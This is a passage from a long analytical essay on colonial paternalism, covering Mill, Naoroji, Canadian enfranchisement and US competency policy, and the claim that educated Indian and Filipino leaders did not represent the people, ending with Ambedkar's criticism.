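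The scale relied on averages, since an occupation is a group and some labourers are wiser than some lawyers. Mill allowed for this in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861) by insisting that even the poorest man must be able to claim the extra votes if he could prove his intelligence, and he proposed voluntary examinations open to anyone. He also limited the extra votes so that the educated could never outvote everyone else and legislate for their own class. He would have refused a vote to people who could not read, write and do simple arithmetic, but he wanted to identify them by having each person copy a sentence and do a sum in front of the registrar.

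Mill used group averages for Englishmen only as a first estimate, which any individual could correct, and he rejected them as a ground for excluding Englishwomen. But he supported a despotism over everyone in India, with no examination by which a subject could earn a vote. Yet he thought some Indians were fit for public business. As an official of the East India Company, he favoured appointing Indians to every post for which they were qualified, and in *The Subjection of Women* he cited Indian rulers as evidence of women's ability. He reported, from years of reading official papers, that three in four of the Hindu principalities that were vigilantly and economically governed were ruled by women.

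Mill's different treatment of India seems hard to reconcile with his scheme of graded votes. He might have replied that women were asking to compete for places in existing institutions, while India had no elected parliament to which anyone could admit the competent. But the scheme was designed for a country whose people differed greatly in education, and it did not require the educated to be a majority. A registrar in Calcutta could have set a sentence in Bengali as easily as one in London could set one in English.

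Mill might also have said that a small Indian electorate would have oppressed other Indians. That argument is stronger, because he limited plural voting at home for fear of class legislation. But it is about harm to others, so it would have justified limits on what those voters could do to other Indians without showing that the voters themselves were immature. His remaining defence is that he was judging societies, not individuals. If that fails, his exception for "backward" peoples violates his own rule about women, because it excludes every competent subject based on an opinion about the rest.

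### Treating people as individuals

Mill's rule resembles the common demand to treat people as individuals. *Differences That Make a Difference* gives the example of an ambitious young woman whom employers avoid because other women have left work to raise children, and who complains, "Don't judge me by my group!" Many people would expect Naoroji to make the same complaint about British rule. But philosophers disagree about whether there is any general duty to treat people as individuals.

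The legal scholar Frederick Schauer is the best-known sceptic. His book *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) defends many uses of generalisations that are sound but have exceptions. It discusses pit bull terriers, which, according to Harvard Magazine's *Profiling, Good and Bad*, made up about 1 per cent of American dogs but caused 20 of the 28 recorded deaths from dog bites between 1983 and 1987. Almost no pit bull has ever killed anyone, yet an official who wants to prevent deaths has good reason to pay attention to the breed.

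People rely on such generalisations all the time. Beeghly (2018), in *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals*, describes a five-year-old who has lost her mother in a grocery shop and goes to somebody in an official-looking uniform, expecting help. The child is judging a stranger by the group he or she seems to belong to. It would be absurd to say she has done something wrong, so judging people this way cannot always be wrong.

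Schauer also denies that evidence about an individual can avoid relying on generalizations. Liu and Liang (2020) quote his remark that "what appears to be an individualized analysis is simply an aggregate of stereotypes". Their example is one person calling another "sweetie". This suggests that the two are a couple only because people who talk like that generally are, even though it seems to be evidence about two particular people.

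The same is true of Naoroji's professorship, which is evidence of his ability only because professors of mathematics can usually reason well. So an official could not have judged him without generalising, but that did not entitle the official to choose any generalisation he liked. "Most Indians are unschooled" and "most professors reason well" both apply to Naoroji, and the one about professors is far more informative about him. Schauer's point refutes the claim that generalising is always wrong, but it does not excuse someone who judges a person by the widest group when he already knows about a narrower one.

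The Danish philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, whom Beeghly quotes, turns that thought into a definition. He says one person treats another as an individual if and only if the treatment takes account of all the relevant information that is reasonably available, statistical or not. The lost child meets this standard because she has only the uniform to go on. An official who ignored Naoroji's published work would fail it, but a viceroy who had never heard of a particular cultivator in Bihar would not fail it merely by relying on what was true of cultivators.

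Beeghly objects that the definition does not explain why people have a claim that cups lack, since nobody would think that someone who ignored available information about a cup in her cupboard had wronged the cup. Beeghly also objects that the definition is too lenient toward the ignorant, and imagines a bigot on a bus who passes a gay rights protest and thinks the protesters degenerate. The more sheltered his upbringing and the less able he is to get off the bus, the less information is reasonably available to him, and the more easily he satisfies the definition. An official who never learned an Indian language or read an Indian newspaper would also satisfy it more easily.

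Lippert-Rasmussen's definition can meet part of the second objection. Which information is reasonably available depends on a person's means and time, and a government that has ruled a country for decades has far more of both than a man on a bus. It can hire translators, read petitions and hold inquiries. If it knows little about its subjects, that is largely because it chose not to find out. The objection about the cup is harder to meet, and it suggests that the definition leaves out something about persons that explains the wrong.

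The American legal scholar Benjamin Eidelson bases treating someone as an individual on respect for their autonomy, the capacity to shape one's own life by one's choices. *Treating People as Individuals* (Eidelson 2013) argues that this does not mean giving up generalisation. In a later article, Eidelson distinguishes respect for a person's individuality from case-by-case decisions, which are often more accurate but have no special moral standing. A law that requires a safety test for every dog considers each dog individually, and whether it is better than a ban on certain breeds depends on the burden of testing and the harm done by mistakes. Eidelson cites a US Supreme Court decision that allowed New York's transit authority to refuse to employ anyone receiving methadone treatment. The Court thought the rule was probably unwise but found that it implied no disrespect for the people it excluded.

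In Eidelson's account, respecting people's individuality requires two things of anyone who judges them. The judge must give reasonable weight to available and relevant evidence of how a person has used her autonomy to shape her life, and must not judge her choices in a way that belittles her capacity to make them. The judge can still use statistical evidence, as long as it does not displace evidence of the person's own choices.

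These conditions identify what was insulting in Crawfurd's paper better than simply complaining that he generalised. If Indian students always fall behind and dishonesty runs through every class, an Indian's decision to go on studying, or to keep honest accounts, hardly counts as evidence about him, because he has already been judged by his origin. Crawfurd could have said that few Indians had yet attended a university and still respected those who had.

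Munch and Knudsen, in *Treating People as Individuals and as Members of Groups*, object that violating someone's autonomy is different from failing to treat him as an individual. A jailer who wrongfully locks someone up violates his autonomy, but may know him very well and have no false picture of him. They propose instead that people have a claim to be recognized as agents, whose actions come from their own beliefs, desires and intentions. Because people also act together, this claim extends to some groups. In one example, a dean reads on a conservative student union's website that it opposes a new university policy, then tells the union at a meeting that it will surely welcome the policy. He has failed to treat its members properly as a group. By the same standard, a government that answered an Indian association's petition by assessing the signatories one at a time would have failed to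 recognize that the association was addressing it. But "Indians" as a census category had no intentions and signed nothing, so its members could not share responsibility for a perjurer's lie as members of a conspiracy might.

Beeghly concludes that the complaint about not being treated as an individual always depends on some further moral objection, and that it covers only some of the cases in which stereotyping is wrong. This does not weaken the group-heterogeneity objection, which can already depend on the principle that others may not rule a competent adult for his own good. That principle requires no general duty to avoid generalisations about job applicants or strangers in uniform. The jailer in Munch and Knudsen's example shows why the principle should be kept separate from the complaint about not being treated as an individual. A viceroy might have read everything Naoroji wrote, judged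 his abilities accurately and still governed him without his consent for his own good. Naoroji could still have objected to being ruled this way, even though the viceroy had made no mistake about him.

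## Tests and exemptions for individuals under colonial rule

Some governments that ruled whole peoples without their consent assessed individual members. An Indian who passed the right examination could join the civil service that ran British India. In Canada and the United States, officials could release an indigenous person from a special legal status that otherwise covered the whole group. These schemes offered the competent subject a way to be judged on his own record. Whether they answered his complaint depends on what the examiners required, how many people passed, and what changed for those who did.

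### Two promises and a competition in London

In the Charter Act of 1833, which renewed the East India Company's authority to govern India, Parliament provided that no native of the Company's territories should be barred from holding office "by reason only of his religion, place of birth, descent, colour". When the Crown took over in 1858, Queen Victoria proclaimed that her subjects "of whatever race or creed" would be freely and impartially admitted to offices for which their education, ability and integrity qualified them.

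Both promises made qualification depend on the individual, whatever most Indians were like. They were also easy to keep formally, because the 1833 clause removed a bar without obliging anyone to appoint an Indian, and the Queen's promise held only "so far as may be".

From 1855, candidates for the senior posts in the Indian Civil Service competed in an open examination. Everyone took the same examination, but it was held in London and had an upper age limit. In 1863, Satyendranath Tagore became the first Indian to pass. Four more passed in 1869, but the examining commissioners disqualified two of them, Surendranath Banerjea and Sripad Babaji Thakur, because records from India seemed to show that they were too old. Indians commonly gave a person's age as the year of life he was in rather than the number of years he had completed. Banerjea went to court, and both men got their places back.

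In the later 1870s the government lowered the maximum age from 21 to 19. The papers were as hard as before, but an Indian now had to leave for England while still a schoolboy to have much chance. The viceroy, Lord Lytton, wrote confidentially in 1878 that the government could never meet Indians' claims to these posts. He said it had been forced to choose between prohibiting them and cheating them, and had chosen the less straightforward course.

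### Naoroji's case for examinations in India

Naoroji's *Essays, Speeches, Addresses and Writings* (1887) includes a paper he read to the East India Association in London on 17 April 1868. He and others had sent the secretary of state for India a memorial asking for examinations to be held in India too. The paper answers nine objections he had since met, although he thought them all irrelevant. He argued that Parliament and the Queen had already decided that qualified Indians should be admitted, so the only question was whether the government would keep its word. Any obstacle that Indian but not English candidates faced, he said, made these promises meaningless.

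One objection was that Indians lacked the ability, integrity and physical energy for the work. Naoroji had a 95-page pamphlet of officials' testimony on the subject, and more in parliamentary reports, but he set nearly all of it aside because it was about Indians in general. The memorial concerned only those who could pass a hard examination and produce satisfactory evidence of character. He therefore wrote to officials who had served in India to ask about educated Indians in responsible posts. Sir William Denison, a former governor of Madras, gave an unfavourable opinion but admitted that some Indians were exceptions. Naoroji replied that the memorial sought admission only for such men, "no matter whether they are few or many".

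This argument went further than his answer to Crawfurd, because it meant that even a true judgment about a whole people would be no reason to exclude a qualified individual. Mill published the same argument about women the following year.

Naoroji also pointed out that the government could dismiss an official who turned out to be inefficient or dishonest, and that it had no duty to promote anyone. A mistaken appointment therefore did less harm, which strengthened the case for testing individuals.

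Three of the nine objections were not about competence. Some critics said that Europeans would dislike serving under Indians, some that Indians should not hold power, and some that every post an Indian won was a post lost to an Englishman. Naoroji called the first a libel on the English and mentioned the Bombay dockyard, where Englishmen had worked under Indian superiors. He thought that stating the last was enough to condemn it. No examination could have satisfied someone who held these views, because they applied to any Indian candidate, however able.

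Naoroji suggested two ways of holding the examination in India. Officials could send the London papers to India and open them on the same day as in London, and examiners could write down the oral questions and answers for the commissioners in London to check. Or the government of India could hold its own examination each year for a small number of places. Naoroji preferred the separate examination because he wanted to avoid a cry of injustice. India had so many more people than England that, in a common examination, more Indians might eventually finish near the top than the secretary of state wanted to appoint, and he might then pass them over for Englishmen with lower marks.

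He accepted that the English part of the service should stay larger than the Indian part. The small allocation he asked for would have guaranteed Indians some places but also limited their number. The request was shrewd, given the government's reluctance, but it conceded a good deal. If British officials had believed that hardly any Indians were competent, they would have had no reason to fear a common examination.

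Another objection was that Indian candidates should first be "Anglicised". Naoroji answered that English-language education in India already did this and left the student with his knowledge of his own country. He still wanted successful candidates to spend about two years in Britain, but only after they had been selected. A Hindu who crossed the sea risked losing his caste, on which his family's marriages and funerals depended. Naoroji thought it unreasonable to ask a man to risk that, and a great deal of money, for an uncertain result. Once selected, he would have a salary, a respected position and perhaps a religious defence. Naoroji recalled that an assembly of learned Brahmins, called by the ruler Holkar, had decided that people who travelled on state business kept their caste. Holding the examination before the voyage would have let many more people afford to sit it, without making it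 easier to pass.

Naoroji used official returns from around 1860 to answer the claim that the government already employed many Indians. More than 1,700 Europeans served in the senior, "covenanted" services, at a cost of over £3 million a year. Only about 600 Indians in government jobs earned £240 a year or more, and about a dozen earned £840 or more. Nothing in his later papers suggests that he was satisfied with what followed. *Poverty of India* (1888) has a part headed "Non-fulfilment of solemn promises", in which he discussed the promises the Duke of Argyll made as secretary of state and then the suspension of nine scholarships.

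Even official praise for an individual could leave the presumption about his people in place. When Shamboonath Pundit, an Indian judge of the High Court in Calcutta, died, the governor-general published the chief justice's tribute to him. The chief justice called him upright, honourable and independent, and said that in his case "the experiment" of appointing a native gentleman had succeeded. Naoroji rightly quoted this as proof that Indians could do such work. But the chief justice had still treated one man's appointment as a test of Indians in general, and nobody described the appointment of an English judge as a test of whether Englishmen could be judges.

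### Canada's enfranchisement law

A successful candidate in India gained a career but kept his legal status. In 1857, the Legislative Council and Assembly of Canada passed *An Act to encourage the gradual Civilization of the Indian Tribes*, which offered a change in legal status. A man could become "enfranchised", meaning that the law would stop treating him as an Indian and give him the rights and liabilities of other subjects.

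An applicant had to be male and at least twenty-one. He had to speak, read and write English or French "readily and well", have enough elementary education, be of good moral character and owe no money. A man no older than forty who could not read or write could still apply if he spoke either language, was sober, hard-working and free from debt, and seemed intelligent enough to manage his own affairs. He then had to behave to the examiners' satisfaction for three years. The examiners were the government's visiting superintendent for the tribe, the tribe's missionary and a third person chosen by the governor.

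A man who passed was entitled to up to fifty acres of his tribe's reserved land and a lump sum in place of his share of its yearly income. By accepting them he gave up any further share in the tribe's existing land and money, and he lost his voice in its proceedings. He held the land only for life and could not sell it. His wife and descendants left the tribe with him, and the law did not require their consent. If he died leaving young children, their mother could stay on the land as long as the head of the Indian department thought she lived "respectably".

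The examination held Indians to a standard of competence that legislators did not set for white colonists. A settler who could not read, drank too much and was deeply in debt was still an ordinary subject.

*Paradises Lost?* (Kirkby, 2020) describes the applications of three Mohawk men soon after the law came in. They belonged to the Six Nations, a confederacy of Haudenosaunee (Iroquois) peoples with a reserve on the Grand River in present-day Ontario. The examiners turned down two of them, Walter and James Kerr, brothers and successful businessmen, because they had debts and lived off the reserve. People in business commonly borrow, so the rule against debt worked against Indians who had done well in the settlers' economy.

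The third man, Elias Hill, was a 21-year-old shoemaker. The examiners made up a test on the spot, asking him to recite the catechism and name the continents, and he passed. One examiner, the missionary Adam Nelles, helped to run the school Hill had attended. Hill's answers showed that he remembered his lessons, but they were poor evidence that he could run a farm or judge a contract. The Six Nations' council of chiefs then refused to give Hill any land. He waited until the mid-1870s, when the Indian department forced the council to accept a settlement in cash.

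### Why so few people were released

Kirkby's table for 1857 to 1900 lists 57 people enfranchised and 25 recorded applications that failed. Thirty-six of the 57 came from one tiny band near Windsor, the Wyandots of Anderdon, whose men voted in 1876 to let members leave together. Eleven successful applicants elsewhere in Ontario and their families made up another twenty, and the last person was in Manitoba. The numbers stayed low in the next century, and EBSCO puts the total between 1867 and 1920 at 102.

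Release did suit some people. Solomon White, the son of the Wyandot chief, was already a lawyer. He became a fairly wealthy landowner and sat for many years in Ontario's legislature.

One of officials' two main explanations for the low numbers was that most Indians were not yet civilised enough. But the Indian Act of 1876 kept the western peoples out of the process until the governor-general chose to admit them. He first did so in 1888, for only three bands, which officials considered "sufficiently far advanced". British Columbia had to wait until 1892 and Manitoba until 1895. Western peoples could not apply before they were admitted, so their lack of successes until then is no evidence about their ability.

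The other explanation was that jealous chiefs held back their ablest men. In 1883 the council of the Beausoleil band on Georgian Bay refused land to an Ojibwe applicant, and the local superintendent attributed this to jealousy of one Indian's advancement. But the council said that once enfranchised, the man would be a white man, and it did not want white men living on the reserve. This was a fair reading of the law, under which enfranchisement would have taken the land from the band and ended the man's membership.

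The complaint about councils is partly true, because an applicant could not complete the process without a council's grant of land. But in 1884 Parliament allowed the government to override the councils, so we can check how much they had been holding applicants back. Of the eleven individual successes in Ontario, two came before the change and nine between then and 1900. That is a very small increase, and all nine came from three bands whose councils had been willing to let members go. If councils had been blocking many eager applicants, far more should have come forward in those sixteen years.

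The best evidence against both explanations is that some highly qualified people never applied. Peter Edmund Jones was a doctor, an elected chief and the first Indian the department appointed as agent for his own band. He would easily have passed, but he didn't apply, because enfranchisement threatened his wish to raise his children as Ojibwe. The Six Nations council told the government in 1875 that it did not want "to lose the services of our educated young men". It had good reason, since each enfranchisement would have taken away a person who could help the group manage its own affairs, making the official judgment of the remaining members look more accurate.

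Department officials could also recommend a man without thinking any better of his people. One agent supported George Clingersmith of the Moravian band, a small Delaware community, because he had good barns and always paid his debts, "which in an Indian is the best recommendation he could have". The agent reported that Clingersmith was half white and had a white wife. The Moravian council agreed to let him leave only after he gave up his share of the band's capital.

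Parliament also kept changing the standard. From 1869 an applicant had to appear "a safe and suitable person" to own land, and in 1876 the law added morality to the requirements. After 1869, a woman who married a white man lost her Indian status without any examination of her competence. The 1876 law also automatically enfranchised any Indian who became a doctor, lawyer, clergyman or university graduate. According to EBSCO, a 1920 amendment let the head of the department enfranchise people against their will. The government had first offered enfranchisement as a reward for competence, but officials now used it to threaten activists, including Frederick Ogilvie Loft, who had founded the League of Indians of Canada two years before the amendment.

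### Competency and ancestry in the United States

The United States divided much tribal land into individual holdings called allotments. At first the government held each allotment in trust, so the owner paid no tax on it and could not sell it. Owners whom officials found competent could receive a "fee patent", which gave them ordinary ownership, so they could sell the land and had to pay tax on it.

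According to *Competency Commissions and Indian Land Policy, 1913–1920*, the commissioner of Indian affairs set up a commission on the Omaha reservation in Nebraska in 1910 to judge the competence of individual Indians. In 1914 the interior secretary, Franklin Lane, proposed another for the Flathead reservation in Montana. Its members were to be an experienced official, the local superintendent and an Indian whom they both accepted.

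In the Office of Indian Affairs' *Report of the Commissioner of Indian Affairs* (1917), Commissioner Cato Sells wrote that the solution was "individual and not collective", and that officials should consider each person in light of his own circumstances and capacity. He then called it "almost an axiom" that an Indian with more white than Indian ancestry had more of the white character, at least in business, though he admitted that this was not always a safe standard.

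On 17 April 1917, the Commissioner of Indian Affairs announced that able-bodied adults of less than one-half Indian "blood" would receive full control of their property as far as the law allowed. Those of one-half or more would receive it only if a careful investigation found them competent. So if two cousins farmed equally well, one might have to prove his competence and the other might not, because of one grandparent's ancestry. An earlier law had already used ancestry to decide ownership among the Chippewas. In a case before the U.S. Supreme Court in the term that began in 1916, government lawyers argued that this law had given certain mixed-blood Chippewas full title "regardless of their competency".

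Sells expected to release nearly everyone with at least half white ancestry, except those who were plainly incompetent. He thought far fewer of the others would qualify, since only about 40 per cent of Indians spoke English. As a safeguard, officials could keep part of an allotment under restriction as a home. He also expected the policy to reduce government spending, and called it the beginning of the end of "the Indian problem". The prospect of savings gave the government a reason to find people competent.

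McMillen (2025) reports that the Indian Office issued more than 32,000 fee patents between 1906 and 1920, more than half of them in the last few years of that period. The patents covered 4.2 million acres, and officials forced around 10,000 of them on their recipients. Patented land became taxable and could be sold, and McMillen calls the consequences devastating. Native owners protested, and their challenges led to a legal precedent that a patent required the owner's consent.

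A few years after the 1917 declaration, the Commissioner of Indian Affairs reported that more than two-thirds of the Indians who had received fee patents had been unable or unwilling to cope with the business skill and greed of "the more competent whites", and that many had lost all their land. The Commissioner also rejected ancestry as the deciding test, reporting that many people with no white ancestry were managing their land well, while some well-educated young men of half or less Indian ancestry had sold theirs cheaply and spent the money on a car.

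The figure of two-thirds is weak evidence that Indians needed guardians. Many competent owners had chosen to keep their land in trust, where it was free of tax, while white buyers who hoped to get land for less than it was worth were helping less capable owners apply for release. The people released were therefore not a fair sample, and officials had also selected many of them by ancestry and released many against their will. The report does not compare them with white farmers facing the same taxes and swindlers. It does show that officials had wrongly released a large number of people, and that the owners suffered for the mistake.

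The losses also show that guardianship can be worth having. An owner who shrewdly kept his land in trust was using a protection he wanted, which is different from being ruled against his will. The commissioner's remedy left little room for that choice. He wanted to test applicants by what they had accomplished on their land or in their trade, which was a much better test than ancestry. But he also proposed barring successful owners from having the trust extended, so an owner who had managed well enough to see its value would lose it for that reason.

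### What the exemptions concede

A government that examines anyone has admitted that individuals can be assessed. These schemes also weaken the excuse that assessment is expensive. Naoroji was asking the government to examine only the candidates who came forward, not all of India's 200 million people, and he expected Indians to accept the cost as a charge on their own revenue.

The rest of the group gained nothing from these admissions. Officials went on treating everyone who had not passed as incompetent, including those who had never applied, and could then cite the small number of passes as evidence for that view. This confuses the number of people released with the number fit to be released. Suppose that 1,000 members of a group meet the standard, that one in ten of them is willing to accept what they would lose by leaving, and that half of those get through the procedure. The government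 then releases 50 people, and an official who takes that as the number of competent members misses the other 950.

In Canada, an applicant for release from the restricted status had to give up his voice in his community, his family's membership of it, and often some of his property. A competent person who refused those terms had not thereby agreed to the restrictions, though a defender could argue that he had. That defence is stronger where release required little sacrifice and the restricted status brought real benefits, as it did for some American landowners, but the government could have asked those owners what they wanted.

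The Indian examination had a different weakness. A man who passed was certified as fit to govern others and could become a magistrate or run a district, but no Indian had elected the government that ruled him and set the policies he carried out. Letting Indians sit the same papers in Calcutta would have removed an unfair obstacle to a career. To answer the objection to despotism itself, the government would have had to give those who passed a share in choosing their rulers, and let them exercise it while remaining members of their own people.

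## The claim that educated leaders did not represent the people

In December 1885, delegates from across India met in Bombay for the first Indian National Congress, which became a yearly political meeting. They asked for elected members on the councils that made India's laws. Most of the delegates were lawyers, journalists, teachers and merchants. An official could hardly call such men incompetent, but he could say they were too different from other Indians to be trusted with power over them.

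The government had anticipated the difficulty. *Lord Dufferin and the Indian National Congress, 1885–1888* (2014) recounts that in the spring of 1884 the viceroy, Lord Ripon, wrote to London that few Indian questions mattered more than how to deal with the growing number of Indians whom the British had educated in Western ideas.

### Lord Dufferin's St Andrew's Day speech

Ripon's successor, Lord Dufferin, gave his answer at a dinner in Calcutta on 30 November 1888, the same day Salisbury spoke in Edinburgh about Naoroji. Dufferin was about to leave India, and the fourth Congress was due to meet in Allahabad within a month.

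Dufferin began with the variety of India's people. He said they spoke 106 languages and ranged from hillmen with stone weapons to gentlemen versed in Western philosophy. His case against the Congress depended on these differences.

He said that no more than five or six per cent of the 200 million people in British India could read and write, and that less than one per cent knew any English. Fewer than 8,000 students had graduated from the universities in thirty-one years. He concluded that only a few thousand Indians had enough education to take an intelligent view of the questions before his government, and he asked how anyone could expect Britain to let this "microscopic minority" control the empire.

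Dufferin also denied that the educated minority spoke for the rest. The Congress wanted to limit the income tax, which the poor did not pay, and Dufferin joked that if its members had represented the "voiceless millions", they would have had orders to multiply the tax by ten. He thought that a country so divided could have no greater blessing than an outside authority that stopped any race, class or religion from dominating the others. Yet he praised the good sense of India's leading men, wanted the government to draw on them more, and had already sent London his own suggestions for reform.

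His figures show that highly educated Indians were rare, but the Congress did not need many of them. George Yule, the Calcutta merchant who presided at Allahabad, asked for councils with half their members elected and half appointed, and was willing to leave the executive a veto, according to the Indian National Congress's *George Yule*. The Spectator understood the plan to mean a council of thirty, which would have had fifteen elected seats, and a few thousand qualified people would have been more than enough to fill them.

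The Spectator expected many Englishmen to find the plan moderate, but thought it would change the vital principle of Indian government, because the secretary of state in London would no longer be able to give final orders. That objection would be a reason to refuse elections even if every cultivator in India supported the Congress.

Dufferin objected, with better reason, that elected councillors in India could block the government's measures without ever having to govern, whereas in Britain an opposition that brings down a government may have to take its place. Naoroji had already acknowledged in 1885 that a defeated government in India would stay in office. But the councillors would have lacked responsibility only because Britain meant to keep the executive for itself, and giving them a share in it would have met the objection.

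### What the argument has to show

Dufferin's reasoning differs from the argument that a whole people is incompetent. It can be set out like this:

1. A few members of this people are competent to govern, but most are not.
2. If the foreign ruler gives up power, the competent few will hold it.
3. Their interests differ from those of the majority, and they will rule for their own benefit.
4. The foreign ruler treats the majority better than they would.
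5. So the foreign ruler should keep power over everyone.

The group-heterogeneity objection does not refute this claim, because the ruler now restricts the educated few for the sake of other people. But his rule is still paternalist toward members of the majority who don't want his protection.

Step 2 leaves out several possibilities, such as a wider electorate or a council that shares power with the existing government. Step 4 also needs its own evidence, because even if an educated class is selfish, foreign officials may be just as selfish.

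Dufferin's joke about the income tax is some evidence for step 3, because people who pay a tax have a reason to oppose it. But his government raised the duty on salt in January 1888, and even the poorest household had to buy salt. The Congress that met that December objected to the increase because it burdened the poor.

His evidence for step 4 is weaker. In the same speech he listed the interests his government had to protect, including more than £220 million of British capital lent to the Indian state or invested in railways and similar enterprises. Private British firms had invested more, he said, on the assumption that English rule would remain dominant. A government with those obligations would not be impartial between Indian taxpayers and British creditors, even if it might be impartial between Hindus and Muslims.

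### Taft and the Filipino elite

American officials used a similar argument in the Philippines, which the United States took from Spain in 1898. Filipinos had set up a republic, and American troops were still fighting its army when President McKinley sent a commission to establish a civil government in 1900. William Howard Taft, a judge and future president, led the commission and became civil governor in 1901.

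An earlier American commission had praised the abilities of educated Filipinos but concluded that the people as a whole lacked the education and political experience to govern the islands. Taft agreed with that conclusion, but he had a lower opinion of educated Filipinos than the commission did. He expected that if the Americans left, a small class of landowners and professional men would rule the poor for its own benefit.

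Some Filipinos gave Taft grounds for this claim. In 1905 a group of them petitioned a visiting party of American congressmen, whom he accompanied as secretary of war. The petitioners argued that a country was fit for self-government if it had a directing class that knew how to govern and a mass of people who knew how to obey, and that the Philippines had both. Their case for independence promised the masses only a change of rulers.

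Taft's remedy was to educate the whole population and extend political rights gradually, which he expected to take a generation or more. His government opened public schools on a large scale, as a sincere guardian would. Yet its rules for local elections gave most of the power to the class he distrusted. Voters had to be men aged 23 or older who had held local office under Spain, met a property or tax threshold, or could speak, read and write English or Spanish. When Filipinos elected their first national assembly in 1907, only about 105,000 men registered, out of a population of more than seven million.

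A tenant who could read only Tagalog and owed money to his landlord could not vote against the landlord's candidate. If the danger was that the rich would exploit the poor, it made little sense to let only the rich vote. In 1916 the US Congress gave the vote to men who could read and write a Philippine language, which Taft's commission could have done fifteen years earlier.

### Naoroji on who may speak for the people

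Two years before Dufferin's speech, Naoroji had claimed that educated Indians had become "the true interpreters and mediators between the masses of our countrymen and our rulers". He was speaking as president of the second Congress, in Calcutta in December 1886, and the address is in his *Essays, Speeches, Addresses and Writings (on Indian Politics)*.

As evidence, Naoroji quoted Sir Bartle Frere, a senior official who had said twenty-five years earlier that educated Indians were the best exponents of English policy and helped to adapt it to Indian conditions. But Frere was praising their ability to explain the government to the people, which someone can do well without knowing what the people want from the government. His praise therefore supports only half of Naoroji's claim.

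Naoroji's stronger argument was about accountability. The government already appointed some Indians to its councils, but he said that they "are not our representatives", and that other Indians had no right to demand an explanation from them. He said English officials could not represent the people either, because even if they came "as angels from heaven", they could not feel as the people felt. He added that elections would help the government too, because the public would then blame its own representatives for bad laws.

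Dufferin's figures show that graduates did not resemble most Indians, but a representative need not resemble the people who choose him. Naoroji, an Indian, went on to represent Central Finsbury in London. It matters more whether people have chosen their representative and can remove him. The Congress was open to criticism on this point too, since associations and public meetings picked its delegates and most Indians had no part in choosing them. But the delegates were asking for elections, which were the obvious way to find out whether they had wider support.

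Naoroji also denied that the educated wanted government posts only for themselves. He argued that India was poor partly because it paid for an expensive foreign administration, and he quoted a letter of January 1886 in which the secretary of state admitted that taxes to pay for it could be politically dangerous. On this view, replacing Englishmen with Indians would help the cultivator as well as the graduate. That is plausible, because an Indian official would spend his salary and pension in India. But the cultivator would still pay the salary, and how much he gained would depend on how high it was and how well the official did his work.

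Another part of the address weakens the claim to interpret the masses. Some critics wanted the Congress to take up social reform. Naoroji replied that its members belonged to many castes and religions, and asked what any of them knew of the home life and feelings of "any class but our own". He thought each community should reform itself and the Congress should keep to questions that affected the whole nation. This was a sensible way to hold a new movement together. But if a Parsi merchant knew too little about Hindu castes to discuss their marriages, a Calcutta barrister may also have known too little about landless labourers to speak for them on rents or wages.

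### A smaller and less accountable minority

Pherozeshah Mehta, a Parsi barrister, presided over the Congress of 1890. By the time his *Speeches and Writings* was published in 1905, he had sat on Bombay's municipal corporation for more than thirty-five years. In an extract from his 1890 address published by the Indian National Congress, he said the movement had survived a number of charges, including that it was a microscopic minority. He added that the British district officers were an even smaller minority and knew the people less well.

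The comparison is fair, because the Indian Civil Service had only about a thousand members, nearly all of them British, while Dufferin's graduates numbered 8,000. If the graduates were too few to govern India, the officials were even fewer. A defender could say that numbers don't matter because the officials were accountable to Parliament, which was elected, though for most of its history by only a small part of the British population.

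Naoroji had examined that defence at the first Congress, in 1885. Under the East India Company, he said, Parliament was independent of India's rulers and could judge complaints against them. After 1858 the secretary of state for India was a member of the cabinet with a majority behind him, so an appeal to Parliament against him was "a mere farce". His council of advisers in London met in secret, and most of its members were retired officials judging their own work. For these reasons the Congress asked for a standing committee of the House of Commons to hear protests from the elected councils it wanted in India.

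An exchange in the Commons shows how weak the connection was between Indian opinion and the British government. In March 1889 Charles Bradlaugh, a radical MP, asked whether the India Office had received the resolutions the Congress had passed at Allahabad nearly three months earlier, including a scheme for electing half of each council. Hansard records that the under-secretary said it had not. British voters could in theory have punished the government for ignoring Indian opinion, but they had little reason to, since they did not live under Indian laws or pay Indian taxes.

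This leaves step 4 of the argument with little support. The officials were few, they were not typical of the people they ruled, and those people could not dismiss them. It does not follow that the graduates would have ruled well. The officials and the graduates could both have been unfit to rule everyone else, and some Indians thought they were.

### Ambedkar's criticism from below

Syed Ahmad Khan, a Muslim educator who opposed the Congress, warned in a speech at Lucknow in 1887 that Hindus would outvote Muslims in any election, and that men of good family would resent taking orders from graduates of humble birth. According to Hansard, an MP asked in the Commons a week after Dufferin's speech whether India's princes and Muslim leaders had complained about Congress publications. Princes and noblemen had their own reasons to fear elections, so their complaints are poor evidence of what the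 voiceless millions wanted.

B. R. Ambedkar's criticism is harder for nationalists to answer. Ambedkar (1891–1956) belonged to the Mahars, a caste that other Hindus treated as untouchable. He earned doctorates in New York and London and later led the drafting of independent India's constitution. In *Annihilation of Caste* (1936) he asked whether Hindus who kept untouchables out of public schools, wells and streets were fit for political power. Nationalists liked to quote Mill's view that one country is not fit to rule another. Ambedkar wrote that anyone who did so "must admit that one class is not fit to rule another class".

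He also attacked the separation of political from social reform that Naoroji had defended in 1886. Naoroji's rule that each community should reform itself works for a custom that affects only the community that practises it, but untouchability is imposed by one community on another. Under this rule, the castes that keep others from using a well would decide whether to let them use it.

So Ambedkar accepted something like step 3. He thought that an Indian government run by the higher castes would probably rule in their interest. But he rejected step 4 at a conference in London in 1930, where British and Indian politicians discussed a new constitution. He said that untouchables could not draw water from the village well or enter the temple before the British came, and still could not after a century and a half of British rule. He concluded that nobody could remove untouchables' grievances as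 well as they could themselves, and that they needed political power to do it. He wanted British officials to give way to a government of the people in which untouchables held a share of power.

In 1932 the British government proposed separate electorates, in which untouchable voters alone would choose certain members of the provincial legislatures. Gandhi, who led the nationalist movement, began a fast against the plan because he thought it would divide Hindus permanently. Ambedkar then agreed to a compromise, the Poona Pact. It gave untouchables 148 reserved seats instead of 71, but untouchable voters could only pick four candidates for each seat in a preliminary round, and all voters in the constituency would make the final choice. Ambedkar worried that in joint elections higher-caste voters, who were usually the majority, would choose the untouchable candidate least likely to trouble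 them.

Arrangements like these are the natural response to the danger in step 3. If a majority or an elite may abuse its power, a constitution can reserve seats for the people at risk, give them rights that courts will enforce, and let them vote. A foreign ruler who cites that danger as a reason to keep all the power has to explain why none of these protections would work.

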